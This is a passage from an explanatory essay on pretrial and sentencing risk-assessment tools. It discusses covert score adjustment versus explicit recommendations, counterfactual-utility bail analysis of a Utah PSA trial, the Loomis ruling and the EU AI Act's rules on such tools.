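Suppose a judge detains anyone with a risk above 25%, but the tool's designers think the threshold should be 40%. Defendants' risks are evenly spread from 0 to 100%. The designers make the tool display 20% for everyone whose true risk is between 20% and 40%. A judge who trusts the tool will release all of these defendants, as the designers hoped. But a judge who knows about the adjustment will realise that a displayed 20% means an average risk of 30%, and will detain them all. The adjustment then puts more people in jail,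 because the judge would have released those with true risks of 20% to 25% if the tool had shown their true risks.

The judge could also give up on the tool and rely on intuition. Cowgill and Stevenson therefore recommend separating predictions from preferences, both in the software's design and in the organisations that run it. Changing the information judges receive has a limited effect when the problem is what they want rather than what they know.

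Correcting a group's scores for biased arrest data makes the scores more accurate. Cowgill and Stevenson, in *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering*, say this could help decision-makers whatever their preferences. But lowering the scores further because the group has suffered too much detention would express a preference, and a judge who disagreed could add the points back.

According to the appendix, steering might succeed if judges don't notice it or if the tool changes what they want. Cowgill and Stevenson doubt that either condition holds in court. Career judges probably have settled views, and they can detect an adjustment without understanding statistics by reading what the tool's advocates say in public.

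That may give judges too much credit. Many of Virginia's judges knew little about their risk tool, so some could probably be steered for years. But covert steering would still be a bad way to make policy, because defendants can't easily challenge a policy that looks like a fact.

### Recommendations that state a policy

If a tool gives judges accurate risk estimates and nothing else, each judge will apply a different threshold. A legislature that wants similar defendants to be treated similarly therefore has a good reason to add a recommendation. In both the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and New York City's tool, a local policy turns the scores into recommendations.

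This is compatible with Cowgill and Stevenson's argument, because the policy is separate from the prediction. A New York judge who thinks the agency is too cautious about violent charges can reject its recommendation and still believe its forecast.

A plain recommendation can even work where an adjusted score fails. If the designers in the earlier example show only "release" for risks below 40% and "detain" for the rest, the people marked "release" have an average risk of 20%. This is below the judge's own threshold of 25%, so a judge with no other information would release them all. However, the judge learns less about each defendant. Real judges also see the criminal record, so they could often pick out the people closest to 40%.

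Recommendations can also affect judges by shifting blame, as Albright argues happened in Kentucky. This makes them a powerful tool for a public body willing to take responsibility for a policy. It also makes them dangerous when the policy omits a legitimate aim, because a judge who departs from the recommendation to serve that aim is more exposed to blame than before. A legislature could go further and penalise overrides. Cowgill and Stevenson point out that a penalty changes judges' incentives but not their information, so it should be assessed as a rule about who decides.

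A sentencing recommendation should therefore list the aims it covers. If it reflects only the risk of reoffending, the form could state that the recommendation does not account for blame or remorse, and that the judge is expected to consider both.

### What regret adds to the payoff

So far, the value of a decision has depended on what the judge did and what happened afterwards. People may also care about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a judge sets cash bail for two defendants and neither is arrested again. Without bail, the first would have been arrested again and the second would not. A standard payoff function gives both decisions the same value, even though making the second defendant pay or go to jail prevented no arrest.

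A counterfactual utility lets the value of a decision depend on what would have happened under the alternatives, as well as on what did happen. It can account for regret over an unnecessary intervention, or for the view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives an example in which 5/6 of defendants (83%) would avoid a new arrest if released, and 6/7 (86%) would avoid one under cash bail. If what a defendant would do under one decision is statistically independent of what they would do under the other, cash bail prevents an arrest for 6/7 × 1/6, or 14% of defendants, and causes one for 5/6 × 1/7, or 12%. Bail might cause an arrest if the defendant loses a job because of it. A decision-maker who gives preventing an arrest half the weight of causing one would compare 7% with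 12% and choose release, even though release leads to more arrests.

The numbers come from an objection to counterfactual utility by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. When they apply the same weights to a choice between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death in Russian roulette, the weights favour the 1 in 6 chance, which is absurd. They conclude that counterfactual utilities break the standard axioms of rational choice and could make someone a "money pump", a person who accepts a series of trades that ends in a certain loss.

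Koch and colleagues reply with a proof that these preferences satisfy the axioms if we describe each option by what would happen under every possible decision. The violations can appear when we describe options only by what actually happens. They also argue that weights that are absurd in Russian roulette can be sensible in court, because cash bail, unlike the choice of a revolver, is state coercion.

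The reply is convincing about consistency, but it doesn't show that any particular set of weights is right. Koch and colleagues accept that different decision-makers may reasonably choose different weights.

The 14% and 12% depend on the independence assumption, which no data can check because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without cash bail. If we assume instead that cash bail never causes an arrest, it prevents one for only 2.4% of defendants. Both assumptions fit the same arrest rates, but under the second, the decision-maker's weights would favour cash bail.

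Earlier work by Koch and Imai showed a way around this. Researchers can estimate the average value of a decision if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for the result of each possible decision, because they then need only the arrest rate under each decision. But an additive utility can't include a special penalty for the combination "arrested because of cash bail".

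### The utility of each bail decision

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies additive utilities to a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. This trial is separate from the smaller one described earlier. It covers 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest. The judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, based on the charges, a short sworn police statement and any criminal records search they chose to run. For a random half of defendants, they also saw the PSA's scores and recommendation.

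The researchers sort defendants into four types, according to whether they would be arrested again under each decision. They set the cost of an arrest after release at 1. The other values are:

- $c$, the cost of imposing cash bail;
- $a$, the cost of an arrest after cash bail, between 0 and 1;
- $r$, the regret when a judge sets cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest if released.

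They also assume a regret of $r \times a$ when a judge releases someone who would have had no new arrest under cash bail. This gives the following utilities:

| Type of defendant | Release | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: no arrest either way | $-ra$ | $-c-r$ |
| Backlash: arrest only after cash bail | $0$ | $-c-a-r$ |
| Preventable: arrest only after release | $-1-ra$ | $-c$ |
| Hopeless: arrest either way | $-1$ | $-c-a$ |

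A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to be each type. Imai and colleagues set out the framework but don't build such a score. If $p_0$ is the risk of arrest after release and $p_1$ the risk after cash bail, the table implies that cash bail is better when

$$p_0 - a\,p_1 > \frac{c + r(1-a)}{1+r}.$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.2 and two defendants each have a 30% risk of arrest if released. Cash bail would cut the first defendant's risk to 10% and the second's to 28%. An ordinary risk score uses only $p_0$, which is equivalent to setting $a$ to zero, so both defendants get cash bail if there is no regret. If $a$ is 0.5, the left side is 0.25 for the first defendant and 0.16 for the second, so only the first gets cash bail. Adding a regret of 0.5 raises the right side from 0.2 to 0.3, and both are released.

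Regret changes only the right side of this rule, which is $c$ when there is no regret. So with two options, changing the cost of cash bail could have the same effect. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that in this case a standard utility can always represent an additive counterfactual one. Regret adds something new when there are more options. Utah judges could choose release, low bail, high bail or detention without bail. With these four decisions and two outcomes, a standard utility needs 8 values, and an unrestricted counterfactual one needs 64.

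Some of the assumptions are odd. A judge who releases a safe defendant loses $ra$, although nothing went wrong, because an additive utility can't limit regret to cases where the other decision would have turned out better. Setting $a$ below 1 means that a crime matters less if it follows cash bail. The victim suffers the same harm either way, so this looks more like a judge's fear of blame than a measure of harm. If $a$ is 1, regret lowers the right side to $c/(1+r)$, which favours cash bail. That is surprising for a term meant to discourage needless severity.

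### When did the PSA improve decisions?

Utah's judges were much stricter than the PSA. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. Even among people whom the PSA recommended releasing, the share released rose only from 20% to 28%.

Whether this was an improvement depends on the values chosen for $a$, $c$ and regret. Imai and colleagues varied $a$ and $c$ from 0 to 1 and tried regrets of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. For each combination, they tested whether decisions with the PSA were better, worse or not clearly either. They did this separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence.

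| Change in values | Effect on the range of values where decisions with the PSA are clearly better |
|---|---|
| Cash bail costs more | wider |
| An arrest or missed date after cash bail costs more | generally wider, but narrower for violent arrests when there is no regret |
| Regret rises from 0 to 0.1 | tends to be wider |
| Regret rises further | the effect weakens |

The first row follows from the extra releases. The last reflects the fact that raising $r$ also raises the regret for releasing someone.

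The trial's raw figures allow a rough estimate of how bad a new arrest can be, relative to a cash bail order, before decisions with the PSA become worse than decisions without it. The simplest version assumes no regret and treats every arrest as equally bad. About 16.2% of defendants were arrested again when the judge didn't have the PSA, and 17.1% when the judge did. The PSA therefore came with about 0.8 more arrests and 5.3 fewer cash bail orders per 100 defendants. Decisions with the PSA were better if a cash bail order is at least 0.16 times, or about a sixth, as bad as an arrest.

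This estimate is very imprecise, because a difference of 0.8 points in arrests could easily be due to chance. The true break-even cost could be zero, or above 0.4. But with only two decisions, the comparison relies on the random assignment and doesn't require the researchers to know why judges set cash bail. Finding the best possible bail rule does require knowing why, and Imai and colleagues could attempt it only because they had nearly everything the judges saw. In a court with live hearings, the data would lack the defendant's manner and the lawyers' arguments.

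### Reporting results when there is no agreed objective

Reporting a single headline number, such as a 20% cut in missed court dates, hides the choice of objective. A study can instead report which values favour each policy and which leave the answer uncertain. Legislators could then see exactly where they disagree. On the Utah figures, one who thinks a cash bail order is a quarter as bad as an arrest would tend to favour the PSA, and one who thinks it is a twentieth as bad would tend to oppose it. Similarly, in Rambachan's results on automating New York bail decisions, the benefit of full automation depended on the cost ratio.

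This approach also works for an aim that nobody has measured, because a researcher can report how much that aim would have to matter to reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example of the last prison place, a researcher with no data on desert could still report that imprisoning the riskier A instead of the more blameworthy B is an improvement only if B's deserved punishment is worth less than a fifth as much as preventing a reoffence. The judge can then decide whether it is worth less than that.

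But the range covers only the aims that were listed. The Utah analysis varies the weights on bail, arrests and missed court dates, so a reader who cares mostly about mercy for the young won't find that aim on the charts. Imai and colleagues note that the utilities could depend on a defendant's characteristics, which would allow youth to count. Remorse would first have to be recorded. Desert could enter as a value attached to punishing a particular offence, but someone would have to choose that value, because it doesn't depend on what the offender would do next.

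Even with a reported range, a court still has to pick a threshold, and officials could pick the part of the range that suits them. Publishing the whole range at least makes this easier to notice.

### Scores at sentencing in Wisconsin

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret and partly because the score described groups rather than him as an individual.

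He lost, but the court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be. Judges may use the scores to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and on what conditions. Even then the score can't be the deciding factor, and the judge must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports containing a score must include a warning to judges about COMPAS's secrecy, its reliance on group data and the concerns about racial disparities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin.

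*Loomis* protects the aims that a score omits by leaving them to the judge. It is stricter than limiting retributivism, under which risk could set the length of a sentence within the limits of desert. But its requirement that judges give reasons is easy to satisfy. A judge swayed by a high score can cite the seriousness of the offence, and the explanation won't show how much the score mattered. The ruling also doesn't specify how much weight remorse or desert should get.

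### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act bans some systems and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The ban covers tools that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, this is because people should be judged on what they have done, not on what a system predicts. Tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime are exempt. A conviction is such a fact, so most sentencing and parole tools would probably be legal.

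They would still be high-risk. The European Commission's page of examples, *Law Enforcement*, lists tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts and tools that probation officers use to advise on parole as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that having a human make the final decision doesn't change the classification. But a hand-made points table might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

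The high-risk duties include documentation, good-quality data, accuracy and human oversight, but they don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for justice and law enforcement systems. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The ban on predictions based solely on profiling has applied since February 2025.

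Other laws already give regulators some power. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, a tool the service had used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found that OxRec relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. These complaints all concern the tool's accuracy and legality, rather than whether reoffending was the right thing to predict.

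The AI Act has much the same gap, because a tool could meet every requirement while predicting an outcome relevant to only one purpose of sentencing. The Act's duties could still expose a biased label or a badly tested model, and human oversight lets a judge consider remorse and what the offender deserves.

A tool that copied judges' past decisions would include those other aims, at least indirectly. It would be high-risk too. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a system that finds similar earlier cases and suggests a decision based on their outcomes. But the same page exempts a program that reads a judge's finished draft and points out facts in the file that the draft doesn't address, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. Such a program could remind a judge that the offender confessed early and repaid the victim,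 but it would have to let the judge decide whether the offender was sincere.
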